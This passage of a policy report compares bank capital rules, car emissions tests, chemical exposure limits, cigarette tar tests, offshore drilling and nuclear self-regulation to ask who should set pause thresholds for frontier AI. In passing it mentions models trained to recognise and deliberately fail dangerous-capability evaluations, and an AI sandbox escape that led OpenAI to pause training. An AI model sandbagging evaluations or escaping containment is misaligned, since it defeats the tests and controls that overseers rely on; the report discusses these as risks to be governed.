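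Banks replied that internal models distinguish between safe and risky loans better than any fixed rule. They said a floor makes them hold too much capital against well-secured mortgages and sound companies without a credit rating, and so rewards riskier lending, as the 1988 accord did. Some of the German evidence supports this argument. The models that supervisors had approved were better than the others at identifying which borrowers would default, even though they understated how many would. *Finalisation of the Basel III reform agenda*, from Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, also points out that some differences between banks' results come from their business models or from options that national rules allow.

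The output floor was due to begin in 2022, but the EU began phasing it in only in 2025. American regulators replaced a contested 2023 plan with new proposals in March 2026, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). *Europe’s next chore* (Wilkes, 2026) describes the American position as a rejection of the output floor that leaves the EU with difficult decisions. The EU has also been considering changes, and *Rewriting the output floor* (Walker, 2026) finds that making temporary relief permanent would offer banks the biggest cut by 2033. Lobbying only partly explains these delays and changes. *Model-Based Capital Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2025) notes that national regulators weigh financial stability against the competitiveness of their own banks. Governments that hope to lead in AI would face the same temptation to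 protect their own companies when setting pause thresholds.

### The European car test

Until 2017, European carmakers measured fuel use with the New European Driving Cycle. A professional driver took the car through a fixed series of speeds on rollers, while instruments captured the exhaust. A separate test measured the car's resistance to motion by letting it coast to a stop. Governments had developed the cycle in stages since 1970 through a United Nations forum in Geneva, where carmakers' associations take part in the technical work.

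The car emissions test procedure left testers a lot of freedom. In *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, Reynaert and Sallee (2019) report that companies removed optional equipment, side mirrors and roof racks, taped over seams in the bodywork and over-inflated the tyres. Engineers could also tune an engine to the speeds in the test cycle, which they knew in advance. The rules did not expressly forbid carmakers from submitting modified cars, and the laboratories depended on carmakers for income.

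Before 2007 the result appeared in advertisements and on labels, but no EU rule penalised companies for a high one. That year the European Commission proposed an average limit of 130 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre for each company's new cars. The limit became law in 2009 and took full effect in 2015. Reynaert and Sallee calculate in their *Online Appendix* that a company whose cars still emitted the 2007 average of 146 grams would have owed a penalty of €1,280 per car. Every company met the limit by 2014.

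To find out how much of the improvement was real, Reynaert and Sallee used records from a Dutch company that issues fuel cards. Drivers entered their mileage at each fill-up, which gave the researchers usable data on 24 million fuel stops by about 266,000 drivers. Cars from the late 1990s used about 12% more fuel on the road than in the test. For cars released in 2014, the gap was almost 55%, and it had grown for every major carmaker. Around 65% of the improvement in official fuel economy since the policy began was false.

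Most of these people drove company cars and did not pay for their own fuel, so they may have driven less economically than others. That could distort the size of the gap in any one year, but it would explain the increase only if their driving had become steadily less economical. The larger weakness is that the rule applied to all carmakers at once and they knew about it years ahead, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. The German banking study is stronger in this respect.

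The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, found a similar trend across Europe in its series *From Laboratory to Road*. By 2018 the series covered about 1.3 million cars from 15 sources in eight countries. The average gap rose from 8% for cars sold in 2001 to about 40% in 2015, then levelled off, at 39% in 2017. The two results are not fully independent, because the ICCT also used the Dutch fuel-card data.

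### Who gained

Reynaert and Sallee conclude that car buyers probably gained overall from misleading fuel figures. Some chose the wrong car because they underestimated what they would spend on fuel, but meeting the limit honestly would have raised prices or pushed buyers towards cars they liked less. In most of the researchers' simulations, the saving on price was much larger than the loss from bad information. The extra emissions harmed everyone else. Valued at $40 per ton of carbon, the damage came to about $1.2 billion a year between 2010 and 2014.

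In the simulations, the limit also roughly tripled what one company would gain by gaming the test while its rivals stayed honest. A strict rule with a weak test therefore puts the most pressure on companies that would prefer to comply properly.

The same could happen with a pause threshold. A lenient test would give users better models sooner, while the risk of a catastrophe would fall on people who had never used them. A regulator could not count on customer complaints to reveal the problem.

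### The newer test

The successor test, WLTP, became compulsory for new types of car in September 2017. It is longer and faster and leaves less room for special preparation. Governments adopted it in the same UN forum, and carmakers supplied engineers and data.

Cars sold in the EU since 2021 also have to record their own fuel use, so officials no longer depend on volunteers or fuel cards. The European Commission published its first results in March 2024. Petrol cars registered in 2021 emitted 23.7% more carbon dioxide on the road than in the test, and diesel cars 18.1% more. The new test therefore made the gap much smaller than it was at its peak.

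The gap was much larger for plug-in hybrids, which emitted 3.5 times their official figures, mainly because the rules overestimated how much people drive on battery power. Suppose a car uses 7 litres per 100 kilometres with its engine running. If the formula assumes 75% electric driving, the official figure is 1.75 litres. If people really drive electrically 30% of the time, the car uses 4.9 litres, or 2.8 times as much. This gap arises without any tampering with the test car. The EU decided to correct the assumption in stages from 2025, and that year the European carmakers' association asked it to drop the correction.

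After a decade of getting low emissions figures out of a test, carmakers also began reporting high ones when their incentives changed. In November 2017 the Commission proposed to set the EU's 2025 and 2030 targets as percentage cuts from carmakers' 2021 emissions, so a high starting figure would make the targets easier to meet. In July 2018 the Commission reported that carmakers were declaring WLTP emissions about 4.5% higher on average than their own tests had measured. It then arranged to use the measured values for the starting point.

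### Legal flexibility and the Volkswagen software

Volkswagen's fraud, which American regulators exposed in September 2015, was a separate matter. The company had installed software in about 11 million diesel cars that detected when a car was being tested and turned up its pollution controls. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States in 2017.

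The fuel studies concern carbon dioxide, and most of the techniques behind that gap were legal or at least not expressly forbidden. This matters for AI because prosecutors can deal with fraud once somebody finds it but can do little about a company that uses the freedom the rules allow. The AI equivalent of Volkswagen's software would be training a model to recognise a dangerous-capability evaluation and fail it, while testing a model with a small token budget is closer to over-inflating a car's tyres for an emissions test.

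Industry also influenced the response to the scandal. The EU had been preparing to test nitrogen oxide emissions on the road, and in October 2015 its member states had to decide how far a car could exceed the laboratory limit in those tests. The Commission initially proposed 1.6 times the limit. Carmakers wanted a higher multiplier, and the member states settled on 2.1 times from 2017 and 1.5 times from 2020. The cut-off therefore changed publicly before any car had been tested under it. A European Parliament inquiry later criticised the over-representation of the car industry in the Commission's working group on these tests.

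### How well the comparison fits AI thresholds

These studies are better evidence on how companies apply a standard than on how they influence its content.

| | Who wrote the standard | Who applied it | What researchers could check later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank capital | Public authorities, after lobbying by banks | Banks, with approval from supervisors | Defaults within a year |
| Car emissions | Governments, with carmakers' technical help | Laboratories that carmakers paid | Fuel use on the road |
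| Frontier AI | Mostly developers | Mostly developers | Capabilities, in part; catastrophic risk, hardly at all |

The bias in the German estimates and most of the gap in the old car test arose after public authorities had fixed the rules. Frontier developers could also skew results under fixed rules, but they choose their own thresholds as well, so the evidence from banking and car emissions may understate how much influence they could have. The evidence on influence over the standards themselves consists of episodes such as the road-test multiplier, and no one can estimate an effect size from those.

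Carmakers had two reasons to report low fuel consumption, since both buyers and regulators liked it. AI developers are less likely to understate what their models can do, because they want customers and investors to see high scores. A pause threshold based on general ability would therefore use numbers that developers also have a reason to exaggerate. They have no such reason when a test measures help with biological weapons, since hardly any legitimate customer will pay more for a high score.

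The more serious difference is that AI risk estimates lack a later check against outcomes. Behn and colleagues could identify a bias because roughly 6,200 of their loan observations ended in default. An AI catastrophe would be rare, so a period without one is little evidence of safety. Suppose ten models have each been in use for three years without a catastrophe, which makes 30 model-years. If each model carried a risk r per year, the chance of such a record would be about e^(−30r), which is still 5% when r is 10%. The record therefore rules out only risks above about 10% a year, a hundred times the limit of 0.001 in the regulator example near the start. Ruling out risks above that limit would take about 3,000 model-years without a catastrophe. And if a developer halts, nobody will be able to observe what the model would have done.

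Bank regulators faced a milder form of this problem with borrowers that almost never default. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Basel Committee, concluded that banks could not model such assets "reliably or robustly". The Committee therefore restricted the use of banks' own estimates, and in some cases ended it. By that reasoning, developers' own estimates of catastrophic risk should carry even less weight.

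Researchers could still check part of what developers report. An outside group could retest a model a year after its release, using only techniques that were available at the time, and compare the result with the developer's original score. With enough models, it could see whether the original scores fell further short when they were close to a threshold. Plosser and Santos's method does not need later outcomes, so researchers could compare several assessors' scores for the same unreleased model. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, each with a few major models a year, so only a large bias would be distinguishable from chance. These checks would also test only how a capability was measured, not whether the threshold was in the right place.

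The corrections were slow even with good data. Almost eleven years passed between the start of Basel II in Germany and the agreement on an output floor, and about seven more before the EU began to apply it. The old car test remained in use for ten years after the Commission proposed fines based on it. At the rate Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in February, the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete would double about 25 times in ten years.

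## Case histories: workplace chemicals, cigarettes, offshore drilling and nuclear power

In banking and car emissions, public authorities wrote the rules and companies exploited the freedom those rules left them. Private bodies wrote the standards for workplace chemicals, cigarettes, offshore drilling and nuclear plant operation, which is closer to how frontier AI thresholds have been set. People were harmed under the chemical, cigarette and drilling standards. Nuclear power in the United States after 1979 is the usual example of an industry that policed itself well.

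### Exposure limits for workplace chemicals

The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH) is a private association of specialists in workplace health, despite its name. Since the 1940s a committee of its volunteers has published Threshold Limit Values, which many countries have copied into law. Each value is a concentration of a substance in the air at which nearly all workers should be able to spend a career without damage to their health, according to ACGIH's *TLV Chemical Substances Introduction*.

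Before 1971 no federal agency regulated hazards across American industry, so companies held most of the data on exposed workers and did not have to share it. In *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values*, Castleman and Ziem (1988) reviewed the published reasons for just under 600 limits given by the committee that set these exposure limits. They judged that unpublished company letters, reports and phone calls had been important for 104 of the limits and the only basis for 15. They could find written copies of far less than half of this material. The chemical company Dow sent nothing when asked about 33 substances.

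Companies also supplied people to draft the limits. In the 1970s the committee gave a Dow toxicologist, Theodore Torkelson, the main responsibility for many Dow products, and gave a DuPont employee the same role for DuPont's. In *American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists*, Castleman and Ziem (1994) counted more than 40 such Dow products and another 20 from DuPont, using minutes they found later. ACGIH answered that the whole committee approved every limit. But the committee typically dealt with 20 to 30 substances at a meeting, and its members were unpaid, so they had little chance of finding a study that the drafter had left out.

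The history of vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC plastic, is the most damaging. Torkelson had recommended a limit of 50 parts per million (ppm) based on his own animal tests, published in 1961. A few years later, on the advice of a scientist at the oil company Esso, the committee proposed lowering its limit from 500 ppm to 50. Its chairman, Herbert Stokinger, then met 50 company representatives in Pittsburgh, who told him that 50 ppm might be too low. Torkelson suggested waiting for more experience. The committee did so, then lowered the limit to 200 ppm in 1971. In 1974 it emerged that vinyl chloride workers had died of a rare liver cancer and that animals had developed similar tumours at 50 ppm. That year the new federal regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), set a limit of 1 ppm, which the industry met and continued to grow.

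This case nearly meets Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. The committee had a health reason for its draft, companies objected, and the committee retreated without published evidence that the higher level was safe. The case lacks proof of what the companies knew about cancer in 1966.

In October 1967 Robert Kehoe, the lead industry's top medical expert, privately urged the committee to drop its limit for tetraethyl lead, a petrol additive made by DuPont, because he "would not take the risk" of exposing men to that much. On 1 April 1968 a DuPont employee reported, apparently by telephone, that workers exposed to more than the limit had nearly normal amounts of lead in their urine. The committee met over the next two days and raised the limit by a third.

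One long-serving member, Hervey Elkins, complained in 1975 that industry representatives often recommended limits far above those their companies used in their own plants. If he was right, the companies' internal limits reflected the danger better than the standards they were helping to write. The AI equivalent would be a developer that privately worried about a model at one test score but publicly argued for a higher pause threshold.

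Roach and Rappaport (1990), in *But They Are Not Thresholds*, examined the studies the committee had cited rather than its membership. They looked for cases where researchers had measured both how much of a substance people breathed and how many of them it affected.

| | 1976 list | 1986 list |
|---|---|---|
| People exposed at or below the limit | 2,706 | 3,238 |
| Share of them affected | 17% | 14% |
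| Variation in harm explained by exposure relative to the limit | 0.5% | 17% |
| Variation in the limits explained by the exposures in the cited studies | 26% | 61% |

About one person in six or seven had been affected at levels that were supposed to protect nearly everyone. The limits predicted harm poorly but predicted workers' existing exposure fairly well, and a typical limit was within a factor of two of the average exposure in the cited studies. Roach and Rappaport concluded that the committee had mostly chosen levels it thought industry could achieve.

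The last row of the table is weaker evidence than it looks. Very poisonous substances tend to have both low limits and low exposures, even when the limits are set honestly. The 1986 figures also include only exposures at or below the limit, which makes the two rise and fall together. Many of the people counted as "affected" were volunteers, in groups of about ten, who had sore eyes or throats. A simpler check by Roach and Rappaport is more convincing. They compared what the committee had written about 28 substances with the original papers, and found that researchers had already reported adverse effects below the limit for 21 of the substances.

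Stokinger defended the limits by saying that in more than 40 years nobody had suffered serious harm while exposures stayed within them. ACGIH told both sets of critics that their criticisms were inaccurate, according to the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Occupational Exposure Limits* (2011). It had also long warned that a small percentage of workers might be affected, though 17% is hard to call small. Paustenbach, Cowan and Sahmel offer a better defence in *The History and Biological Basis of Occupational Exposure Limits for Chemical Agents* (2011). They argue that the limits spared millions of people serious illness, and that large companies usually reduced exposures when a limit fell. They admit that Stokinger's claim is debatable for substances that later turned out to cause cancer. On this account the limits were a case of weak capture, since workers were better off with them than with no limits.

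ACGIH first responded by removing references to unpublished company material from its documents. In most cases it did not reconsider the limits based on that material, as Castleman and Ziem complained. Its practice seems to have improved since. The Pump Handle (2007), a public-health blog, noted that ACGIH had changed its procedures, though people employed by management still took part, and that its limit for silica dust was by then a quarter of the legal limit. ACGIH's *Operations Manual TLV CS* (2021) calls for limits based on peer-reviewed research and a process free of conflicts of interest.

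Most of the exposure limits on the 1968 list still apply. When Congress created OSHA, it gave the agency two years to adopt existing standards in bulk, to give workers some protection quickly, and OSHA adopted almost the entire list. In 1989 it tried to replace those limits with ACGIH's 1987 ones, though the government's own research institute thought 98 of the new limits were too weak. Some companies sued, arguing that the new limits were too strict, and a court struck them down in 1992. The ruling brought back the 1968 limits, according to Rachel's Environment and Health Weekly, an environmental newsletter.

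OSHA's first limits were a stopgap, but many still apply more than fifty years later. Similarly, the need for speed can justify developer-written AI thresholds only as a stopgap.

### Tar and nicotine

From the 1960s, smokers worried about their health could buy cigarettes marketed as lower in tar, based on measurements from a smoking machine. An ISO committee publishes the international method for these measurements, and much of the technical work behind it took place at CORESTA, a research association whose members are mainly tobacco companies. In *Whose standard is it, anyway* (2001), Bialous and Yach traced the industry's role using internal company documents made public by American lawsuits. They argued that every smoking-machine standard derived from a method the companies had developed on their own.

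The machine draws a two-second, 35-millilitre puff from a cigarette once a minute and collects what comes through the filter. Chemists at the American Tobacco Company used the same settings in 1936. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted a very similar test in 1967 and said at the time that the test did not measure what any particular person inhaled.

Manufacturers reduced the readings largely by making tiny holes in the filter, which let in air that dilutes each puff. The machine's holder leaves the holes open, but smokers often cover them with their lips or fingers. People who want a certain amount of nicotine also take bigger puffs, or more of them, when the smoke is weak. Laboratories now have a second, more intense method that allows for this by taking a 55-millilitre puff every 30 seconds with all the holes blocked. *The Effects of Filter Ventilation and Expanded Tobacco*, a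 study of Australian cigarettes, describes both methods.

Suppose half of each puff on the original machine is air from the holes. The machine then draws 17.5 millilitres of undiluted smoke a minute, while someone who smokes like the intense machine draws 110 millilitres, about six times as much. The cigarette burns down sooner, so the difference per cigarette is smaller but still large. When the Dutch public-health institute retested 100 brands in 2018, each produced at least twice its official amount of tar, and one produced 26 times its official amount.

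The tobacco companies designed cigarettes around the test, as carmakers did with cars, so nobody had to falsify a reading. The companies' own researchers had known since at least the 1970s that smokers made up for weak cigarettes. The AI equivalent would be a test with a fixed token budget when people in practice use twenty times as many tokens.

Rivals exposed one of the worst cases. In 1980 Brown & Williamson launched Barclay, a cigarette that tested at 1 milligram of tar. Its filter had air channels that a smoker's lips squeezed shut but the testing machine's holder did not. Competitors complained, and the FTC concluded that the proper figure was between 3 and 7 milligrams. But the competitors objected only to a trick they were not using. They all sold ventilated cigarettes, so none of them had a reason to attack the test itself. Frontier developers may similarly expose each other's unusual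 shortcuts but not the ones they all use.

Baker (2014), in *The Development and Significance of Standards for Smoking-Machine Methodology*, accuses Bialous and Yach of building their case on a few highly selective quotations. Baker was a scientist at British American Tobacco and Yach worked for the World Health Organization, so neither was neutral. Baker's side is right that machines need fixed settings if laboratories are to get the same result twice, and that no setting can match every smoker. That justifies using the test to compare similar products, but not to tell people how much tar they will inhale or to set a legal limit.

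Since 2004 the EU has limited cigarettes sold there to 10 milligrams of tar each, measured by the ISO method, and it kept that limit when it revised its tobacco law in 2014. In the United States, a federal judge found in 2006 that the cigarette companies had deceived smokers about "light" cigarettes, and the FTC withdrew its support for the test in 2008. ISO's own standards for intense smoking tests date from 2018, as *Analysis of six aromatic amines in the mainstream smoke of tobacco products* records, about eighteen years after Canada began to require such a test. Under the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, the member countries themselves are to propose guidelines for testing emissions, according to *Development and Validation of a Tobacco Testing Laboratories Assessment Tool*.

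### Offshore drilling

The American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's main lobbying organisation in Washington, has also written technical standards for the industry since the 1920s. By 2010 the Minerals Management Service, the federal agency in charge of offshore drilling, had copied dozens of API standards into its regulations. Committees of engineers from oil companies and their suppliers wrote these standards, which covered matters such as pipe strength, well cementing and the upkeep of blowout preventers, the stacks of valves meant to seal a well in an emergency.

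On 20 April 2010 a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon rig. The explosion killed 11 people, and almost five million barrels of oil escaped before engineers capped the well in July. President Obama appointed a national commission to investigate, and it published its report, *Deep Water*, in January 2011.

The commission thought that API could not reliably write safety standards while it was also lobbying against costly regulation. Industry officials had told the commission that API's standards no longer reflected the industry's best practice and had become a "lowest common denominator" that nearly every operator could already meet. Roach and Rappaport had found the same pattern in the chemical limits. The commission added that because the government relied on API's standards, their weaknesses had spread to the whole federal system. It based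 these conclusions on testimony and its own judgement, and did not compare API's standards with anyone else's.

API also influenced what stayed out of the regulations. In 1991 the Minerals Management Service proposed that each operator have a formal plan for managing safety. API offered to write a recommended practice instead and published it in 1993. The agency left the practice voluntary, and it became compulsory only in October 2010, six months after the blowout.

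*Deep Water* blames the accident mainly on bad management at BP and two contractors, Halliburton and Transocean, not on an API standard. But an omission from the standards did matter on the last day. To test whether the cement at the bottom of the well was holding, the crew lowered the pressure inside the well and watched whether it rose again, which would mean that oil or gas was getting in. The pressure in the drill pipe rose to 1,400 pounds per square inch. Someone offered an explanation that the commission's experts later rejected. The crew then tried again on a different pipe, saw no flow, and decided that the well had passed. Neither the federal rules nor API's standards required this test or explained how to run it or interpret the result.

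The men on the rig were behind schedule and had good reason to hope the test would pass. No written rule defined a failure, so they could keep looking for a reading that supported a pass. Anthropic's staff survey also had no published pass mark.

The regulator, the Minerals Management Service, was also weak. It collected billions of dollars from the companies it inspected, and it had too few inspectors with too little training. The commission reported that between 2004 and 2009 offshore workers in American waters died at more than four times the European rate per hour worked, although many of the same companies operated in both places. Differences in weather, water depth or record-keeping might explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it.

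After the spill, the government broke up the agency and tightened the rules on wells, then relaxed some of them in 2019. The commission wanted the industry to found a safety institute modelled on the one in nuclear power, and said it had to be separate from API. The companies set up a Center for Offshore Safety in 2011, but made it part of API.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a stuck valve and confused operators led to the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Hardly any radiation escaped, but the accident turned much of the public against nuclear power. Before the end of the year the electricity companies that ran America's reactors had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. Many of its early staff came from the navy's nuclear submarine programme, which had a reputation for strictness.

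INPO writes standards for running nuclear plants, including operator training, maintenance and learning from mistakes. Every year or two, a team that includes staff from other companies' plants spends about two weeks on site and grades the plant from 1 to 5. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), for which the political scientist Joseph Rees studied the system from the inside, describes an annual meeting where chief executives learned how every plant had scored. Those at the bottom had to sit among peers who knew their results. The industry's mutual insurer also charged less for well-run plants.

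Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two in 1990. The improvement cannot be credited to INPO alone, because the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued many new requirements in the same years and every plant was subject to both.

Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant, also in Pennsylvania, shows how much INPO depended on the regulator. INPO criticised the plant's management for years but could not get it to change. In March 1987 the NRC learned that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO's peer pressure worked only after the shutdown. Its president wrote a scathing letter to the company's board, and the company's chief executive soon left.

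INPO's visitors and the NRC's inspectors both missed corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers there found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. The public also cannot read INPO's grades. A campaign group sued to see some of INPO's reports, but in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could keep them confidential because INPO had provided them voluntarily. INPO's supporters say managers would be less frank if the reports were public. That is plausible, but confidentiality leaves outsiders relying on the regulator to read them.

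### Why INPO worked, and whether AI is similar

Scholars usually begin with the reason in Rees's title: after Three Mile Island, every utility believed that another serious accident at any plant could close them all, so each had a selfish interest in the others' safety. They also faced a regulator that could shut them down. A third reason, which gets less attention, is that most utilities had a regional monopoly and could pass the cost of safety on to customers, so they lost nothing by helping each other.

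| | Workplace chemicals | Cigarettes | Offshore drilling | Nuclear power | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one company's accident hurt the others? | Rarely | No | Yes, for months | Yes, for decades | Probably, if it is bad enough |
| Could a public body stop a company? | Not before 1971 | Hardly, before 2009 | Yes, but it was weak | Yes | Yes in the EU; case by case in the US |
| Do the companies compete? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Very little | Yes, intensely |
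| How do outsiders learn of a failure? | From illness, years later | From smokers' blood and lungs | From a blowout | From inspectors based at the plant | Mostly from the company |

Shared exposure to accidents was not enough to make oil companies police one another. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout, the government suspended deepwater drilling by every company for about five months, so BP's accident hurt its rivals too. They had not expected this and had done little to police BP beforehand. Frontier developers may be in the same position now. No rival is known to have stopped when OpenAI paused its training after the sandbox escape. A much worse accident could give AI companies the sense of common danger that nuclear utilities had, but the accident itself would do serious harm.

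AI regulation falls somewhere between that of oil and nuclear power. Both the EU and the American government can stop individual models, but the United States has no AI agency like the NRC, which has its own engineers, publishes its rules in advance and keeps inspectors at plants all year. The White House accord resembles INPO in its regular company meetings and outside auditors, but it did not create such an agency.

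AI differs most from nuclear power in how much its companies compete. A utility in Ohio could tell one in Georgia exactly how it had nearly damaged a reactor, because the two did not compete. Anthropic kept much of METR's evidence from the public for fear of speeding up its rivals. In AI, the same documents often contain both safety evidence and trade secrets. The commission on the oil spill foresaw a milder version of this problem for drilling companies, which guard their methods, but hoped they would not treat safety as a trade secret.

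The comparison with these industries favours AI in some respects. A handful of AI companies can agree on a standard more easily than the fifty or so utilities of 1979 could. Many of the companies' employees and some of their chief executives say publicly that the technology might kill people, whereas no tobacco company said this about cigarettes. Independent researchers can test a model, but only after it goes on sale.

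But INPO is a poor precedent for letting developers write a pause threshold, even if all these conditions held, because it never decided when a reactor had to shut down. The NRC set those limits in each plant's licence, and INPO asked its members to do better than the licence required. The government tried only once to leave a legal duty to INPO. Congress had ordered the NRC to regulate operator training, but the NRC relied on INPO's voluntary programme instead, and in 1990 an appeals court told it to write binding rules.

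### How scholars come to study these cases

Researchers found most of this evidence because of scandals. Bialous and Yach could read the tobacco companies' files because the companies had lost or settled large lawsuits. Hardly anyone outside the oil business had thought about API's standards before the Gulf of Mexico oil spill. A standard that has worked well for eighty years, such as one for pipe threads, doesn't prompt a national commission to study it.

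Scholars' choice of cases could greatly distort the literature. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 industry-written standards fail badly, and that scholars write about half of the failures but only 1% of the others. They will publish 25 accounts of failure and about 10 of success. A reader would conclude that about 70% of such standards fail, when the true figure is 5%. The INPO case is biased in the opposite direction, because writers on self-regulation chose it for its unusual success.

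Some less famous successes have the same features as nuclear power. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published its first code for steam boilers in 1915, after boilers had regularly exploded and killed people for decades. Manufacturers helped write it, along with others who would suffer from a lax rule, including insurers, who paid for the explosions. States made the code law, and boiler explosions became rare, although better steel and welding also helped. No insurer today stands to lose enough from an AI catastrophe to play that role.

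A study that starts from a complete list of companies avoids most of this bias. The chemical industry launched a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care in the United States in 1988, four years after a leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the toxic emissions of members with those of chemical companies that had not joined. The members improved no faster, and if anything more slowly. Companies with worse records may have been keener to join, which weakens the comparison, but King and Lenox tracked each company's progress over several years as well as comparing emission levels. The members had as much reason as the utilities to fear each other's accidents, but at the time no outsider checked whether they kept their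 promises, and the programme had no real penalty for breaking them.

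## Rules meant to limit developer influence, and how they have worked

To stop an industry from controlling the standards it must meet, legislators can limit its seats on the standards committee, let a regulator reject its draft, have officials write the text, send in outsiders to take the measurements, or set the limit in a statute. Other industries have used some of these arrangements for decades. For frontier AI, most are proposals or only a few months old.

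Experts tend to favor thresholds set by third parties. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer et al., 2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 ways to reduce the risks of the largest models. One was a risk or capability limit, set by a third party such as a regulator or standards body, that would require a company to halt development or release immediately when a model crossed it. Between 51% and 78% of the experts agreed that this would be effective, depending on the type of risk, and 97% thought it technically feasible.

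These figures do not show that a majority wanted such limits because, as Uuk and colleagues warn, an expert may think a measure would work and still not support adopting it. They also asked respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it, and these assumptions are the points most in doubt. Only about six of the 76 respondents worked in industry, and three quarters of the 303 people invited did not complete the survey.

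### Balanced seats

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits the private bodies that write many American standards. Its best-known safeguard limits any one interest, such as manufacturers, to a third of the seats on a committee that writes safety standards.

ANSI (2025) says only that a committee "should" have a balance of interests. The historical criterion is that no interest holds more than one third of the seats on a committee for safety standards, or a majority on a committee for other standards. A committee that falls short must try to recruit other members, but ANSI does not tell it to stop work in the meantime, and ANSI's council can approve a different formula. ANSI does forbid any one interest to dominate the process, but nobody has to test for dominance unless an affected party complains in writing.

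ANSI's disclosure rules are stricter and would address some of the complaints about JTC 21. Anyone with a direct interest can ask for the name, affiliation and interest category of every committee member. Committees typically classify consultants by the interests of the employers or sponsors they represent.

Even an exact one-third limit could leave developers with considerable power. Suppose a committee on pause thresholds had five developers, five business users of AI and five members from universities and civil society. ANSI gives a two-thirds majority of votes cast, excluding abstentions, as an example of consensus. Under that rule, developers and business users, who may both want the next model soon, could pass a lenient cut-off with ten of the 15 votes. Developers could also block a strict cut-off if one other member abstained, because nine votes out of 14 is only 64%.

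A dispute over electrical wiring shows how companies can bypass a balanced committee. The National Fire Protection Association publishes the National Electrical Code, which many American states and cities adopt as law. By 1980, one of its technical panels had approved plastic pipes as an alternative to steel for protecting wires, but the members at the annual meeting had the final vote, and almost anyone could join. Steel companies recruited 230 people to join and vote against plastic. One company brought 155 of them, including the wife of a sales director. Members rejected the proposal by 394 votes to 390.

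The association's board rejected an appeal because the steel companies had not broken its rules. A maker of plastic pipes then sued under antitrust law and won, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict in 1988. The specialist panel had approved the plastic pipes, but the open meeting rejected them. A rule about seats on one committee does not cover the other stages where people decide on the text. It also covers voting but not drafting, which is the bigger gap for frontier AI, where only a few people are likely to do the writing.

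### A public veto

The American electricity industry writes its own reliability standards, but a federal regulator can reject them. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which utilities founded in the 1960s, at first published voluntary standards for keeping the grid stable. In August 2003 a blackout that began in Ohio cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Two years later Congress authorized mandatory standards.

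Industry experts still draft each standard, and companies, customers and public bodies vote on it. NERC's independent board then adopts it, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves it or sends it back. FERC can also order NERC to write a standard on a particular subject, but it cannot write one itself, and it must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise.

FERC used these powers in 2007, when it approved 83 of the first 107 standards submitted and ordered improvements to 56 of the 83. The system can also work quickly once FERC gives an order. In March 2014, about a year after gunmen damaged 17 transformers at a California substation, FERC gave NERC 90 days to produce a physical security standard. NERC met the deadline, and FERC approved the standard that November.

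Cold weather is a much worse example. In February 2011 freezing temperatures shut down power plants in Texas and neighbouring states, and millions of customers lost electricity. FERC's staff and NERC recommended that owners protect their plants against cold, but the industry got only voluntary guidance. In February 2021 another freeze caused much longer blackouts in Texas, and more than 200 people died.

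In 2023, FERC approved a standard for protecting power plants against extreme cold. It exempted plants with technical, commercial or operational constraints, which the owners could define themselves. FERC told NERC to tighten the exemption, found the next version still too vague in 2024, and approved a third version in September 2025, more than fourteen years after the first freeze. A pause threshold that exempted models their developer considered adequately safeguarded would have the same defect, and a regulator with a veto might need several attempts to remove it.

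At first, the industry could also vote down a standard that FERC had ordered. After FERC objected in 2010, NERC gave its board the power to bypass the vote. The board did not use that power until 2024.

The main weakness of a veto is that companies can carry on as before while a new draft is written. When FERC returned a standard, power companies operated under the old rules or under none. If an AI regulator rejected a lenient pause threshold, developers could keep training with no threshold, so the regulator would be under pressure to accept a poor one. Congress could reverse this pressure by forbidding developers to train more capable models until the regulator had approved a threshold, which would give them a strong reason to submit an acceptable draft quickly.

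### Public authorship

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies undertook to define their own thresholds, and 27 countries and the EU announced that they would define thresholds too, before the next summit in France. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, took the governments' announcement as a sign that they were willing to challenge limits that companies set for themselves. The French summit, held in February 2025, produced no such government thresholds.

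Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can adopt *common specifications*, technical rules that its own officials prepare. Companies that follow them are presumed to comply with the law, as with a harmonised standard, while those that don't must show that their own solution is at least equivalent.

Some of the common specifications the Commission has used in other fields contain numbers. Its 2022 specifications for high-risk medical tests set minimum accuracy figures for HIV tests, including how many samples from healthy blood donors a test must correctly identify as negative. Officials can therefore write a cut-off when the science is settled and they have expert help. But an HIV test either detects a known infection or does not, and researchers can check it against thousands of blood samples, while nobody has a comparable set of dangerous AI models.

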